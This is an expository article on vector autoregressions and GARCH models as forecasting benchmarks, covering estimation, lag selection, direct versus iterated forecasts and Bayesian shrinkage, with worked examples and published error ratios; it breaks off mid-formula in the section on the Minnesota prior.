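# Vector Autoregression and GARCH Models as Benchmarks for Machine-Learning Forecasts

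## What the two models forecast and why they serve as benchmarks

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several time series together by regressing each one on its own past values and those of the others. Christopher Sims brought the VAR into macroeconomics in 1980, and macroeconomists use it to forecast quantities such as inflation, output and interest rates. GARCH, short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, forecasts how variable a series will be and is used mainly for the variance of financial returns. Robert Engle published its predecessor, ARCH, in 1982, and Tim Bollerslev generalized it in 1986. Researchers who propose a new forecasting method, now often one from machine learning, commonly use one of these established models as a benchmark and report how much smaller the new method's errors are.

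### The conditional mean and the conditional variance

A time series is a sequence of observations of one quantity in date order, such as quarterly inflation or the daily return on a share index (the percentage change in its price). A lag is a value from an earlier period, so the first lag of quarterly inflation is last quarter's figure. The forecaster makes a forecast at date $t$, the forecast origin, for $h$ periods ahead, where $h$ is the horizon. The information set, $\mathcal{F}_t$, is everything the forecaster may use at the origin.

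A VAR forecasts the conditional mean, $E[y_{t+h}\mid \mathcal{F}_t]$, where $y$ is a list of several variables. The conditional mean is the average outcome $h$ periods ahead given what the forecaster knows at time $t$, and no other forecast has a smaller expected squared error. A VAR models several series jointly because one may help predict another. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, fitted a three-variable VAR to quarterly US data for 1960 to 2000 and found that past unemployment helps predict inflation, while past inflation and past unemployment both help predict the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the US central bank steers.

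GARCH forecasts how widely returns spread around their mean. Tomorrow's return is $r_{t+1}=\mu_{t+1}+e_{t+1}$, where $\mu_{t+1}$ is its conditional mean and $e_{t+1}$ is the innovation, the part the model could not predict one period earlier. The conditional variance is $\sigma^2_{t+1}=E[e_{t+1}^2\mid\mathcal{F}_t]$, where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the information available at time $t$, and its square root is the volatility. If the conditional mean is zero every day but the volatility is 0.5 percent in a calm month and 3 percent in a crisis, a bank that knows this can estimate how much capital to hold against a fall, even though it cannot predict whether the market will rise tomorrow.

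Both models are easiest to interpret when the data are stationary, meaning that the mean, the variance and the correlation between values a given time apart do not change over time. Share prices are not stationary because they drift upward for decades, but returns come much closer. A stationary series can still have changing risk. Engle (2001) points out in *GARCH 101* that a GARCH process can have a constant long-run variance while its conditional variance moves around that level from day to day.

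### Direction and size in daily returns

Daily share returns show how different the two forecasting problems are. In *Risk and Volatility*, Engle (2004) computed the autocorrelations of daily returns, meaning their correlations with returns some days earlier, for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1990 to late 2003. The average daily return was 0.03 percent, tiny next to the standard deviation of 1.04 percent. Almost none of the autocorrelations exceeded the conventional threshold for significance, 0.033. When he squared the returns, which discards their sign and keeps their size, every autocorrelation in his plot was positive and significant. In his earlier tutorial, the autocorrelation of squared returns for a mixed portfolio of US shares and bonds in the 1990s was 0.210 at a lag of one day and still 0.083 at fifteen days.

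Those correlations are modest, but the pattern is widespread and has long been known. Bollerslev (2022), in *The Story of GARCH*, traces it to Benoit Mandelbrot's 1963 remark that large price changes tend to follow large ones, whatever their sign. In 2001, Rama Cont included both parts of the pattern, the absence of autocorrelation in returns and the clustering of volatility, in a list of eleven regularities of financial returns. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, retested all eleven on intraday trades in thirty large US stocks over five months of 2018 and 2019, and found clear support for eight.

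The direction of returns is nearly unpredictable, though small traces of predictability do appear. *The Bounce Has No Direction* (2026) reports that daily returns on SPY, a heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, have a first autocorrelation of −0.081, more than seven standard errors below zero. A correlation of that size accounts for less than one percent of the variance of returns (0.081 squared is 0.0066), and the paper found essentially no statistical support for a rule of buying after a fall. The predictable part was the size of the next move. Conventional standard errors also overstate the significance of such a result because, as Engle noted of his own plot, the true thresholds are wider when variance changes over time.

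More elaborate methods have not made daily returns much easier to predict. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) forecasts daily returns on individual US stocks with CatBoost, a machine-learning program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The forecasts had the right sign about 51 percent of the time. Their out-of-sample R², which is negative when squared errors exceed those of a naive constant forecast, lay between −0.25 and −0.03 percent. Using the same forecasts to rank stocks and trade the extremes every day still produced annualized returns above 40 percent before trading costs, although at the highest cost level considered, 0.40 percent, every strategy in the paper's cost tables lost its advantage. A very weak signal can therefore matter when an investor spreads it over many stocks, but for a single index, the variance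 is the part of tomorrow's return worth modelling.

### The random walk, the AR(1) and relative accuracy

Two forecasts are so simple that even a VAR has to justify itself against them. The random walk forecast is "no change": whatever the horizon, the forecast equals the latest value. Applied to the logarithm of a share price, it amounts to forecasting a return of zero. The first-order autoregression, AR(1), uses one lag of one series:

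$$y_{t+1}=c+\phi y_t+e_{t+1}, \qquad E[y_{t+h}\mid y_t]=m+\phi^h(y_t-m),$$

where $m=c/(1-\phi)$ is the long-run mean and $\phi$, between −1 and 1, measures persistence. Take inflation that averages 2 percent, stands at 4 percent now and has $\phi=0.8$. The AR(1) forecast is 3.6 percent for next quarter, about 2.8 percent for a year ahead and 2.3 percent for two years ahead. The random walk forecast stays at 4 percent throughout. Which does better depends on how quickly inflation really returns to its average, and a VAR adds something only if the other variables improve on both.

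The comparison has to be out-of-sample, on outcomes that played no part in fitting or choosing the model, because a model with enough coefficients can fit any past. Forecasters usually simulate this: they estimate the model on data up to some date, forecast, move the date forward one period and repeat. They then summarize the errors $e$ by the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) and divide by that of the benchmark, $b$:

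$$\text{relative RMSFE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t e_{t+h}^2}{\sum_t e_{b,t+h}^2}}.$$

A value of 0.90 means errors 10 percent smaller than the benchmark's by this measure, and a value above one means the benchmark was better. Stock and Watson ran such an exercise for 1985 to 2000, with data that included later revisions. They compared their VAR with a random walk and with an autoregression that used four lags of each series. Dividing their published errors gives these ratios for the VAR:

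| Series | Horizon | VAR relative to random walk | VAR relative to autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2 quarters | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Inflation | 8 quarters | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment | 2 quarters | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Unemployment | 8 quarters | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Federal funds rate | 2 quarters | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Federal funds rate | 8 quarters | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Two quarters ahead, most of the VAR's advantage in forecasting inflation disappears when it is compared with an autoregression, and its advantage for unemployment becomes a slight disadvantage. Eight quarters ahead, the VAR still forecasts unemployment and the interest rate clearly better than the autoregression does.

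More recent evidence is less favourable to VARs. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, forecast up to 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, using only the figures published at the time of each forecast. One of their models, a Bayesian VAR (BVAR), pulls its coefficients towards simple values. Its median relative RMSFE against an AR(1) was 0.991 one month ahead and 1.029 twelve months ahead, and the share of series it forecast more accurately than the AR(1) fell from 53 to 17 percent. Results varied widely between series; one month ahead, the BVAR's error was about 14 percent smaller than the AR(1)'s for payroll employment and 56 percent larger for the federal funds rate. The more sophisticated classical model is therefore not always the harder one to beat, so it is worth comparing the two on each series.

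### Where VAR and GARCH came from

Some macroeconomic models of the 1970s had hundreds of equations. In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Sims (1980) objected that each equation left out most of the model's variables and that builders treated many variables as exogenous, or determined outside the system. One version of a model from the Federal Reserve Board and MIT had more than 90 exogenous variables, while most of its equations contained no more than six or eight variables. Sims thought that builders treated many variables as exogenous by default, some because explaining them would have taken a great deal of work, such as farm prices and export volumes, and others because they were policy instruments, such as the central bank's discount rate, even though these plainly respond in part to the economy. He called the resulting claims to have separated causes from effects "incredible".

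Sims's alternative, which he demonstrated on six variables, was to explain every variable within the system and estimate the coefficients from the data, imposing little in advance beyond a limit on the number of lags. He did not argue that the large models forecast badly, and he conceded that false restrictions may not harm a forecast and may even improve it, since a restricted estimate in a big system can have smaller errors than an unrestricted one. This is a problem for the unrestricted VAR because its number of coefficients grows quickly with the size of the system. Stock and Watson counted 333 in a system of nine variables and four lags, too many to estimate reliably from macroeconomic data.

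ARCH also began with a macroeconomic question. In 1979, while on sabbatical at the London School of Economics, Engle wanted to test Milton Friedman's conjecture that uncertainty about inflation, more than its level, deters investment and brings on recessions. The conjecture could hold only if uncertainty changed over time. The main tool for tracking volatility was then the rolling standard deviation, which gives equal weight to, say, the last 22 trading days and none to anything earlier. Engle's model instead used the data to estimate the weights on past squared forecast errors. He applied it to British inflation and found that uncertainty varied, but not in step with the business cycle, which gave little support to Friedman's conjecture.

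Bollerslev was a graduate student working for Engle in the winter of 1984–85 when a visiting econometrician, David Hendry, asked whether the model could take a more general form. The next day Bollerslev programmed a version in which the variance depends on its own previous value as well as on the latest squared innovation, so the effect of old surprises fades gradually instead of dropping out all at once. His first published application was also to inflation, in the United States. The model spread to finance because daily prices are plentiful and investors pay to avoid risk.

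### The machine-learning competitors

Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, review most of the methods that researchers now compare with these models. Regularized regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients; one version, the LASSO, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient boosting, combine many decision trees, each of which sorts observations by a sequence of yes-or-no rules. A recurrent network processes a series one period at a time and updates a numerical summary of everything so far. A transformer is a neural network that assigns a weight to each part of its input and recalculates those weights for every new input. A time-series foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a large collection of series for use on new ones. In zero-shot forecasting, the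 user supplies the history of a new series without changing the network's parameters.

These families overlap, since many foundation models are transformers, and more complex models have not always forecast better. Chen and Wang report that DLinear, which is little more than two linear maps for trend and season, matched or outperformed several early transformers on the tests that the transformers' designers favoured. Later foundation models have done much better on general-purpose collections of time series. DLinear's results are a reason to include a simple model in a comparison from the start.

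### What makes a benchmark useful

A benchmark should leave its user few choices, because each one is a chance to make it worse, deliberately or not. An AR(1) has two coefficients, and the simplest GARCH model, GARCH(1,1), needs three parameters for the variance. A VAR requires more choices, since the user has to pick the variables, the lags and any shrinkage, and careless choices produce a benchmark that almost any model can beat. It also helps if a benchmark's statistical properties are known. An econometrician can test whether a fitted GARCH model has left clustering in its residuals, but Chen and Wang note that classical hypothesis-testing tools do not carry over directly to many modern forecasting models.

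A benchmark should be easy to estimate because a proper evaluation requires re-estimating it at every forecast origin, often several hundred times, and because sceptical readers can more easily repeat the work. Least squares is enough for an ordinary VAR, and standard software has long included GARCH. This advantage may be shrinking. Carriero and colleagues pretrained their own small foundation model, also named MACROCAST, in about 28 hours on one graphics processor and can adapt it to a new month's data in nine minutes.

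Both models also serve as benchmarks because of their forecasting record. By 2001 Stock and Watson described small VARs as an established benchmark for new forecasting systems, though they warned that systems of two or three variables are often unstable and forecast poorly. Bollerslev calls GARCH(1,1) "surprisingly difficult to convincingly beat" out of sample, even with the many more complicated GARCH models. He also reports that models built on intraday prices have since proved superior where such prices exist. Beating GARCH(1,1) on an actively traded share is therefore weaker evidence for a new model than beating it on a series with only daily or monthly data.

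The choice of benchmark can determine whether a new model looks like an improvement. Suppose a neural network forecasts inflation with an RMSFE of 1.6 percentage points, and a random walk has an RMSFE of 2.0. The network's relative RMSFE is 0.80, a 20 percent gain. But if an AR(1) has an RMSFE of 1.5 on the same data, the network's relative RMSFE against it is 1.6/1.5, or 1.07. Its errors are 7 percent larger, and the user would do better with the simpler two-coefficient model. When a paper reports both models relative to the random walk, the reader can recover this comparison by dividing one ratio by the other, here 0.80 by 0.75, provided both ratios cover the same series, horizon and forecast origins. It also helps to check whether the ratio uses squared errors or their root, because a 20 percent cut in RMSFE is a 36 percent cut in mean squared error, and abstracts tend to report the larger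 number.

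## Estimating a vector autoregression and forecasting with it

A VAR with $K$ variables and $p$ lags, or VAR($p$), has one equation for each variable. Stacked together, the equations are

$$y_t=c+A_1y_{t-1}+\cdots+A_py_{t-p}+u_t,$$

where $y_t$ lists the $K$ values at date $t$, $c$ holds the intercepts and each $A_i$ is a $K\times K$ matrix of coefficients. The number in row 2, column 1 of $A_1$, for example, is the weight on last period's value of the first variable in the equation for the second. The vector $u_t$ contains the innovations. The model assumes that they average zero, are uncorrelated with earlier innovations and have the same covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, at every date. Innovations to different variables in the same period may be correlated, and usually are. If the innovations are also independent over time, as Lütkepohl notes in the encyclopedia entry *Vector autoregressive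 models*, the VAR's forecast is the conditional mean. If they are merely uncorrelated, it is still the best linear forecast.

A VAR is stable if the effect of every innovation eventually dies out. The formal condition is that every solution $z$ of

$$\det(I-A_1z-\cdots-A_pz^p)=0$$

lies outside the unit circle, meaning $|z|>1$. Statistical software often prints the reciprocals of these solutions, which must then be smaller than one in absolute value, and users call both of them roots. The reciprocals are easier to interpret, since a root of 0.9 means that one component of the forecast shrinks by 10 percent a period. A stable VAR has a constant mean, and its forecasts approach that mean as the horizon lengthens.

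### A two-variable example

Suppose that two variables follow a VAR(1) with zero intercepts and

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.1\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With a single lag, the reciprocals of the roots are the eigenvalues of $A$, which solve $\lambda^2-1.2\lambda+0.33=0$. They are about 0.77 and 0.43, so the system is stable. If the variables are now 2 and 1, the forecasts for next period are $0.5\times2+0.1\times1=1.1$ and $0.2\times2+0.7\times1=1.1$. Putting these forecasts back into the same equations gives 0.66 and 0.99 for the period after, which econometricians call iterated forecasts.

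The one-step error is $u_{t+1}$, which has a variance of 1 for each variable. The two-step error is $Au_{t+1}+u_{t+2}$, because next period's shock also affects the period after, and its covariance matrix is $\Sigma+A\Sigma A'$. For the first variable the extra term is $0.5^2+0.1^2+2(0.5)(0.1)(0.5)=0.31$, so the two-step error variance is 1.31. For the second it is 1.67. At longer horizons the variances level off at about 1.55 and 2.83, the variances of the two series, because by then the forecast is just the mean.

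All of this assumes that $A$ is known. In simulations, *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (2024) compares the true VAR with an estimated VAR of the correct form and finds that the gap between their forecast errors widens with the horizon, because estimation error accumulates with each iteration.

A VAR can forecast only very slightly better than an AR(1) even when the VAR is the true model. In the example, the best AR(1) for the first variable has a coefficient of 0.59 and a one-step error variance of 1.016. The VAR's RMSFE relative to the best AR(1) is 0.992 for the first variable and 0.982 for the second. A variable's own past already reflects much of what the other variable's past would add. Estimation error can cancel a gain this small. As a rule of thumb, each coefficient estimated from $T$ observations adds about $1/T$ of the innovation variance to the one-step error variance.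 The VAR has one more coefficient per equation than the AR(1), so with fewer than about 60 observations the misspecified AR(1) should forecast the first variable better.

### Why least squares is enough

Collect the data in a matrix $Y$, with one column per date, and the regressors (a constant and all the lags) in a matrix $Z$. Ordinary least squares (OLS) applied to each equation gives

$$\hat B=YZ'(ZZ')^{-1},$$

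where each row of $\hat B$ holds the coefficients of one equation. Since the innovations are correlated across equations, one might expect to do better by estimating all the equations jointly, with a method that uses $\Sigma$. Generalized least squares is such a method, and in a VAR it gives exactly the same answer.

The reason is that OLS leaves residuals that are uncorrelated, within the sample, with the regressors of their own equation. In a VAR every equation has the same regressors. The residuals of the unemployment equation are therefore also uncorrelated with everything on the right-hand side of the inflation equation, and they offer no further help in estimating its coefficients. The algebra confirms this. If $\operatorname{vec}$ stacks the columns of a matrix and $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of another, the generalized estimator is

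$$\left[(ZZ')\otimes\Sigma^{-1}\right]^{-1}(Z\otimes\Sigma^{-1})\operatorname{vec}(Y)=\left[(ZZ')^{-1}Z\otimes I\right]\operatorname{vec}(Y),$$

and $\Sigma$ has cancelled.

The same cancellation makes OLS equal to maximum likelihood if the innovations are normal and the first $p$ observations are treated as fixed starting values. Maximizing the likelihood for any given $\Sigma$ is then generalized least squares, so it gives the OLS coefficients. Without normality, OLS is still consistent under standard assumptions but may not be the most efficient estimator. OLS also stops being equivalent to the joint method if the user removes some lags from some equations, because the equations then have different regressors. Lütkepohl notes that other estimators may be more efficient in that case.

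### Variables and transformations

Each equation has $Kp+1$ coefficients, so adding a fourth variable to a three-variable system with four lags raises the number per equation from 13 to 17. With 100 quarterly observations, the rule of thumb implies that the new variable must reduce the innovation variance by about 4 percent to offset the added estimation error. Unrestricted VARs are therefore usually small, and larger ones rely on Bayesian priors. Chen and Wang's worked example, for instance, has three variables: US consumer prices, industrial production and the federal funds rate.

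Most economic series need some transformation first. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series*, followed a common procedure for 170 monthly US series. They took logarithms of quantities, indices and price levels, left interest rates and unemployment rates as they were, and then differenced each series as often as needed to make it approximately stationary. The difference of a logarithm is close to a proportional change, and multiplying it by 1,200 for monthly data, or 400 for quarterly data, gives an annual percentage rate. Practitioners disagree about whether to difference the logarithm of prices once or twice. Marcellino and colleagues tried both and found the same general pattern of results.

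A model fitted to changes forecasts changes, so a forecaster who needs the level adds the predicted changes to the last observed level. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) does this with BVAR forecasts of inflation up to twelve months ahead. It calculates the variance of the cumulated forecast by adding the variances at each step, assuming that errors at different steps are independent, but in an iterated forecast they generally are not. If the two variables in the example above are changes, the step variances of the first sum to 1 + 1.31 = 2.31, but the variance of its cumulated two-period error is 3.41, because a surprise in the first period affects both periods. The point forecast is the same either way, but an interval based on 2.31 would be about 18 percent too narrow.

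### Unit roots, cointegration and what differencing discards

Differencing a series can remove a unit root. A series has a unit root if one of its autoregressive roots equals one, as in a random walk, so the effect of an innovation never fades. Spurious regression occurs when regressing one random walk on an unrelated one produces a high R² and a large t-statistic, which happens often because the two series can move together or apart for long stretches by chance. A VAR in levels is less prone to this problem because each equation includes the dependent variable's own lags, but Stock and Watson warn that standard inference can still mislead when variables are highly persistent.

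Differencing every series removes that danger but may also throw away useful information. Two series with unit roots are cointegrated if some linear combination of them is stationary. Short-term and long-term interest rates are a common example: each may wander, while the gap between them keeps returning to its average. Subtracting $y_{t-1}$ from both sides of the VAR and rearranging gives the error-correction form, which displays such relations directly:

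$$\Delta y_t=c+\Pi y_{t-1}+\sum_{i=1}^{p-1}\Gamma_i\,\Delta y_{t-i}+u_t,$$

with $\Pi=-(I-A_1-\cdots-A_p)$ and $\Gamma_i=-(A_{i+1}+\cdots+A_p)$. If the variables need at most one difference to become stationary, the rank of $\Pi$, its number of linearly independent rows, determines what to do. Full rank means that the variables are stationary in levels. A rank of zero means that $\Pi$ is zero, and a VAR in differences loses nothing. At a rank $r$ in between, $\Pi=\alpha\beta'$, where the $r$ columns of $\beta$ define the stationary combinations and $\alpha$ measures how quickly each variable responds when a combination is away from its average. The standard procedure for estimating $r$ and these matrices is due to Søren Johansen.

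Suppose the long rate is 2 percentage points further above the short rate than usual, and the entries of $\alpha$ are −0.1 for the long rate and 0.2 for the short rate. If neither rate has moved recently, the error-correction model forecasts that the long rate will fall by 0.2 points and the short rate will rise by 0.4. The excess gap shrinks to 1.4 points after one period and about 0.5 after four. A VAR in differences omits $\alpha\beta'y_{t-1}$, so with no recent movement and no average drift, it forecasts no change in either rate, and the excess gap stays at 2 points at every horizon.

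This omission does the most harm at long horizons. Chen and Wang note that a model in differences may still forecast short-run movements well. They consider the error-correction model the appropriate benchmark where a long-run relation must hold. A forecaster who suspects cointegration but does not know its form can also fit the VAR in levels, which leaves $\Pi$ unrestricted. Lütkepohl (2011), in a longer paper also titled *Vector autoregressive models*, gives this as the main advantage of a VAR in levels over an error-correction model.

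### How many lags

Forecasters usually choose $p$ by minimizing an information criterion. The two most common are Akaike's (AIC) and the Bayesian criterion (BIC):

$$\text{AIC}(m)=\log\det\hat\Sigma_m+\frac{2}{T}mK^2,\qquad \text{BIC}(m)=\log\det\hat\Sigma_m+\frac{\log T}{T}mK^2.$$

Here $\hat\Sigma_m$ is the residual covariance matrix of a VAR with $m$ lags. Its determinant measures the unexplained variation, which falls as $m$ rises, while the penalty grows. The user fits every order up to some maximum, preferably on the same observations, and keeps the one with the lowest criterion value. With three variables and 160 observations, one more lag must reduce the determinant by at least 11 percent to lower AIC and 25 percent to lower BIC. The threshold for the Hannan–Quinn criterion lies between these two.

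Large-sample theory favours BIC. If the true order is finite, the probability that BIC selects it approaches one as the sample grows, whereas AIC has no such guarantee. Hellstern and Shojaie (2025), in *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion*, simulated a single series with two true lags, and AIC chose the correct order only about 60 percent of the time with 2,000 observations and hardly more often with 5,000. In a ten-variable system with three true lags, however, AIC was nearly always correct from 2,000 observations onwards, while BIC and Hannan–Quinn performed poorly in small samples. Gonzalo and Pitarakis likewise found that AIC's tendency to choose too many lags soon becomes irrelevant as the number of variables grows. All the criteria then tend to choose low orders, and AIC performs best by far. The penalties become severe because each extra lag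 adds many coefficients, 100 in a ten-variable system. *Order determination in general vector autoregressions* extends the consistency theory for such criteria to systems with unit roots and explosive roots, so a forecaster can choose the lags before deciding whether to difference the data.

Macroeconomic samples are much shorter than 2,000 observations, and the greater risk with them is choosing too few lags. *Local Projections vs. VARs* (2021) simulated 6,000 processes meant to resemble US macroeconomic data. The 90th percentile of the lag length chosen by AIC was at most two for every process, so AIC almost never indicated that a four-lag VAR was misspecified, even where the misspecification was substantial. *Impulse response analysis in vector autoregressions with unknown lag order* adds that too few lags do more harm to long-run forecasts than too many, because a VAR with too few often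 understates how long movements persist and may give misleadingly narrow intervals. Ivanov and Kilian (2001) recommend AIC for monthly VARs in *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag-Order Selection for Vector Autoregressions*. They judged it by the accuracy of impulse responses, which are the estimated effects of a shock over time, so their result is only indirect evidence about forecasts.

Marcellino and colleagues found that in single-series autoregressions for prices, wages and money, using twelve lags instead of four cut the mean squared error of twelve-month forecasts by an average of 20 percent. Relative to the same four-lag models, choosing the lags by AIC cut it by 17 percent, and choosing them by BIC cut it by only 5 percent. For all other series, twelve lags raised the mean squared error by 3 percent. A benchmark for inflation should therefore include a version with long lags or lags chosen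 by AIC, because BIC may select so few lags that the benchmark becomes much easier to beat.

### The estimation window and the longer horizons

At each forecast origin, the user must decide how much past data to use. An expanding window includes everything since the start of the sample, while a rolling window keeps a fixed number of recent observations. Rolling windows adapt faster if the coefficients change, but they estimate the coefficients much less precisely. A ten-year window of quarterly data has only 40 observations for estimating the 13 coefficients in each equation of a three-variable VAR with four lags. Chen and Wang advise choosing the type and length of window on earlier validation data, before looking at the test period. In their test, they refitted the models every December and kept the coefficients fixed for the next twelve monthly origins, which required one-twelfth as many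 fits as monthly re-estimation.

For horizons beyond one period, the alternative to iterating the one-step model is a direct forecast, which uses a separate regression of $y_{t+h}$ on $y_t$ and its lags for each horizon $h$. Iterating uses the data more efficiently if the one-step model is right, but errors in that model's specification carry over to longer horizons. A direct forecast is more robust to misspecification, but its coefficients are noisier. Economic theory cannot determine which effect is larger. *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* notes that it depends on the sample size, the horizon, the process behind the data and the method of choosing lags.

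Marcellino and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,000 randomly drawn pairs of US series, with forecasts from 1979 to 2002. The table gives the average ratio of the direct VAR's mean squared error to the iterated VAR's, so a number above one favours iteration.

| Lag choice | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 12 lags | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
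| BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| AIC | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

Iterated forecasts did better at long horizons whatever the lag choice. The small advantage of direct forecasts under BIC probably comes from the series on prices, wages and money. In the single-series results for that group, direct forecasts with four lags had mean squared errors 13 percent lower than iterated ones twelve months ahead. This advantage vanished when both used twelve lags, because direct estimation was largely making up for the missing lags.

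A forecaster can also use the data to choose the method, the number of lags and the amount of shrinkage together. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, derive a criterion for this that estimates the expected squared error at a given horizon. In their simulations, this approach did only slightly worse than a standard Bayesian procedure when the VAR was correctly specified, and substantially better when it was not. An iterated VAR with lags chosen by AIC is a sensible default benchmark, but a direct VAR is a useful addition because many machine-learning forecasts are direct. If a neural network beats the iterated VAR at twelve months but not the direct one, its advantage may come more from direct estimation than from the network.

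### Stock and Watson's US system

Stock and Watson made most of these choices in the simplest way. Their three variables are the annualized quarterly change in the GDP price index, the unemployment rate and the federal funds rate, with the last two in levels. They fixed the lag length at four, estimated the 39 coefficients by OLS on an expanding window from 1960, and iterated the forecasts. The earliest forecasts, made in 1985, rested on about 100 quarters of data. The root mean squared errors behind the ratios given earlier, in percentage points, are:

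| Series | Horizon | Random walk | Autoregression | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2 quarters | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Inflation | 4 quarters | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Inflation | 8 quarters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unemployment | 2 quarters | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Unemployment | 4 quarters | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Unemployment | 8 quarters | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Federal funds rate | 2 quarters | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
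| Federal funds rate | 4 quarters | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| Federal funds rate | 8 quarters | 2.18 | 1.92 | 1.70 |

Stock and Watson conclude from these results that the VAR does no worse than the autoregression. This is slightly generous, since the autoregression is ahead by 0.01 points for unemployment at two and four quarters, though a difference that small means little. The VAR's larger gains at eight quarters are also uncertain, because the period from 1985 to 2000 contains only about eight separate eight-quarter periods, and one or two turning points in the economy could account for much of the improvement.

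The errors for unemployment and the interest rate grow with the horizon, but those for inflation do not. The inflation target is the average rate over the whole forecast period, in which quarterly noise partly cancels, while the other two targets are values in the final quarter. Errors are therefore not comparable between studies that define the target differently, even if both report eight-quarter inflation forecasts.

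The same paper gives the standard errors that the VAR implies when fitted to the whole sample. For the interest rate, these are 1.84 points at four quarters and 2.44 at eight, compared with actual errors of 1.07 and 1.70. The full sample includes the turbulent 1970s and early 1980s, and a model with one constant $\Sigma$ averages them with the calmer years that followed. The VAR's point forecasts were useful after 1985, but intervals based on these standard errors would have been much too wide.

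### Signs of a badly built VAR

Autocorrelated residuals are a sign that the model has missed something predictable. With 160 observations, most residual autocorrelations should lie within about 0.16 of zero, and a portmanteau test checks several lags together. The usual remedy is to add lags, but autocorrelation at a lag of four quarters or twelve months may instead come from a seasonal pattern missing from the model.

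Explosive roots are more damaging. If the largest inverse root of a monthly VAR is 1.02, part of the forecast's distance from the mean grows by 61 percent over 24 months, whereas with a root of 0.98 it shrinks by 38 percent. The two estimates can be statistically indistinguishable. Trending series in levels, short windows and extreme observations all make explosive estimates more likely. Checking the roots at every forecast origin is worthwhile because a few explosive forecasts can dominate a benchmark's RMSFE and make any competitor look good.

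The coefficients should also stay reasonably similar throughout the sample. Stock and Watson cite changes in how central banks set interest rates as one cause of instability in small VARs. Plotting the coefficients as the window expands, or comparing the two halves of the sample, will reveal large shifts. A rolling window may then help, although it makes the estimates less precise, as described above.

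A VAR with too many lags fits the sample much better than it forecasts new data. For example, a monthly VAR with seven variables and twelve lags has 85 coefficients per equation. When it is fitted to 20 years of data (240 observations), the variance of its residuals is about 35 percent below that of the true innovations, and the variance of its one-step forecast errors is at least 35 percent above it. With three lags, the system has 22 coefficients per equation, and both figures fall to about 9 percent if three lags are enough to describe the data.

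## Shrinkage and changing volatility in large vector autoregressions

A monthly VAR with 20 variables and 12 lags has 20 × 12 + 1 = 241 coefficients in each equation, or 4,820 in total. Sixty years of monthly data provide about $T = 720$ observations. Estimation error raises the variance of the one-step forecast error by a fraction of roughly $1/T$ for each coefficient in the equation, which comes to a third here. The true increase is closer to a half, because this rule of thumb understates the effect when an equation has so many coefficients.

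Least squares estimates are roughly unbiased, so their errors would average out over many samples, but a forecaster has only one sample. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. If the true coefficient is 0.05 and its unbiased estimate has a standard error of 0.15, the estimate has an expected squared error of 0.0225. Setting the coefficient to zero gives 0.0025, one-ninth as much. A large VAR probably contains many such coefficients, and the errors in all of them affect its forecasts.

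Dropping variables is a crude way to reduce the variance. Litterman (1986), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, objected that including a variable in the usual way treats its coefficient as completely unknown, while excluding it treats the coefficient as known to be zero. Shrinkage keeps the variable and pulls its coefficient part of the way towards a simple value. Litterman simulated a regression on six variables of declining importance 3,000 times. With 31 observations and a true R² of 0.27, the mean squared error of the coefficients was 1.02 for least squares on all six variables, 0.56 for the best smaller regression and 0.38 for shrinkage. The shrinkage error rose to 0.52 when he deliberately set the prior variance four times too high. When the R² was 0.97, shrinkage and least squares on all six were almost equally accurate.

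### The Minnesota prior

A Bayesian expresses the simple value as a prior, a probability distribution for the coefficient before seeing the data. Combining it with the data gives the posterior distribution. For one coefficient treated alone, with estimate $\hat b$, standard error $s$, prior mean $m$ and prior standard deviation $\tau$, the posterior mean is

$$w\hat b+(1-w)m,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

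Suppose the estimate is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.15, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.10. Then $w=0.01/0.0325=0.31$ and the posterior mean is about 0.09. If more data reduced the standard error to 0.05, the weight would rise to 0.8 and the posterior mean to 0.24. In a real VAR the regressors are correlated, so the coefficients do not shrink independently, but the same trade-off applies.

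The Minnesota prior, which Litterman and colleagues developed in that state, sets $m$ and $\tau$ for every coefficient from a few numbers. Its centre is a random walk with drift: the coefficient on a variable's own first lag has a prior mean of 1 and all other lag coefficients have a prior mean of 0. The prior standard deviation of the coefficient on lag $\ell$ of variable $j$ in the equation for variable $i$ is

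$$\frac{\lambda}{\ell}\ \text{ if } i=j,\qquad \frac{\theta\lambda}{\ell}\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_j}\ \text{ if } i\neq j.$$

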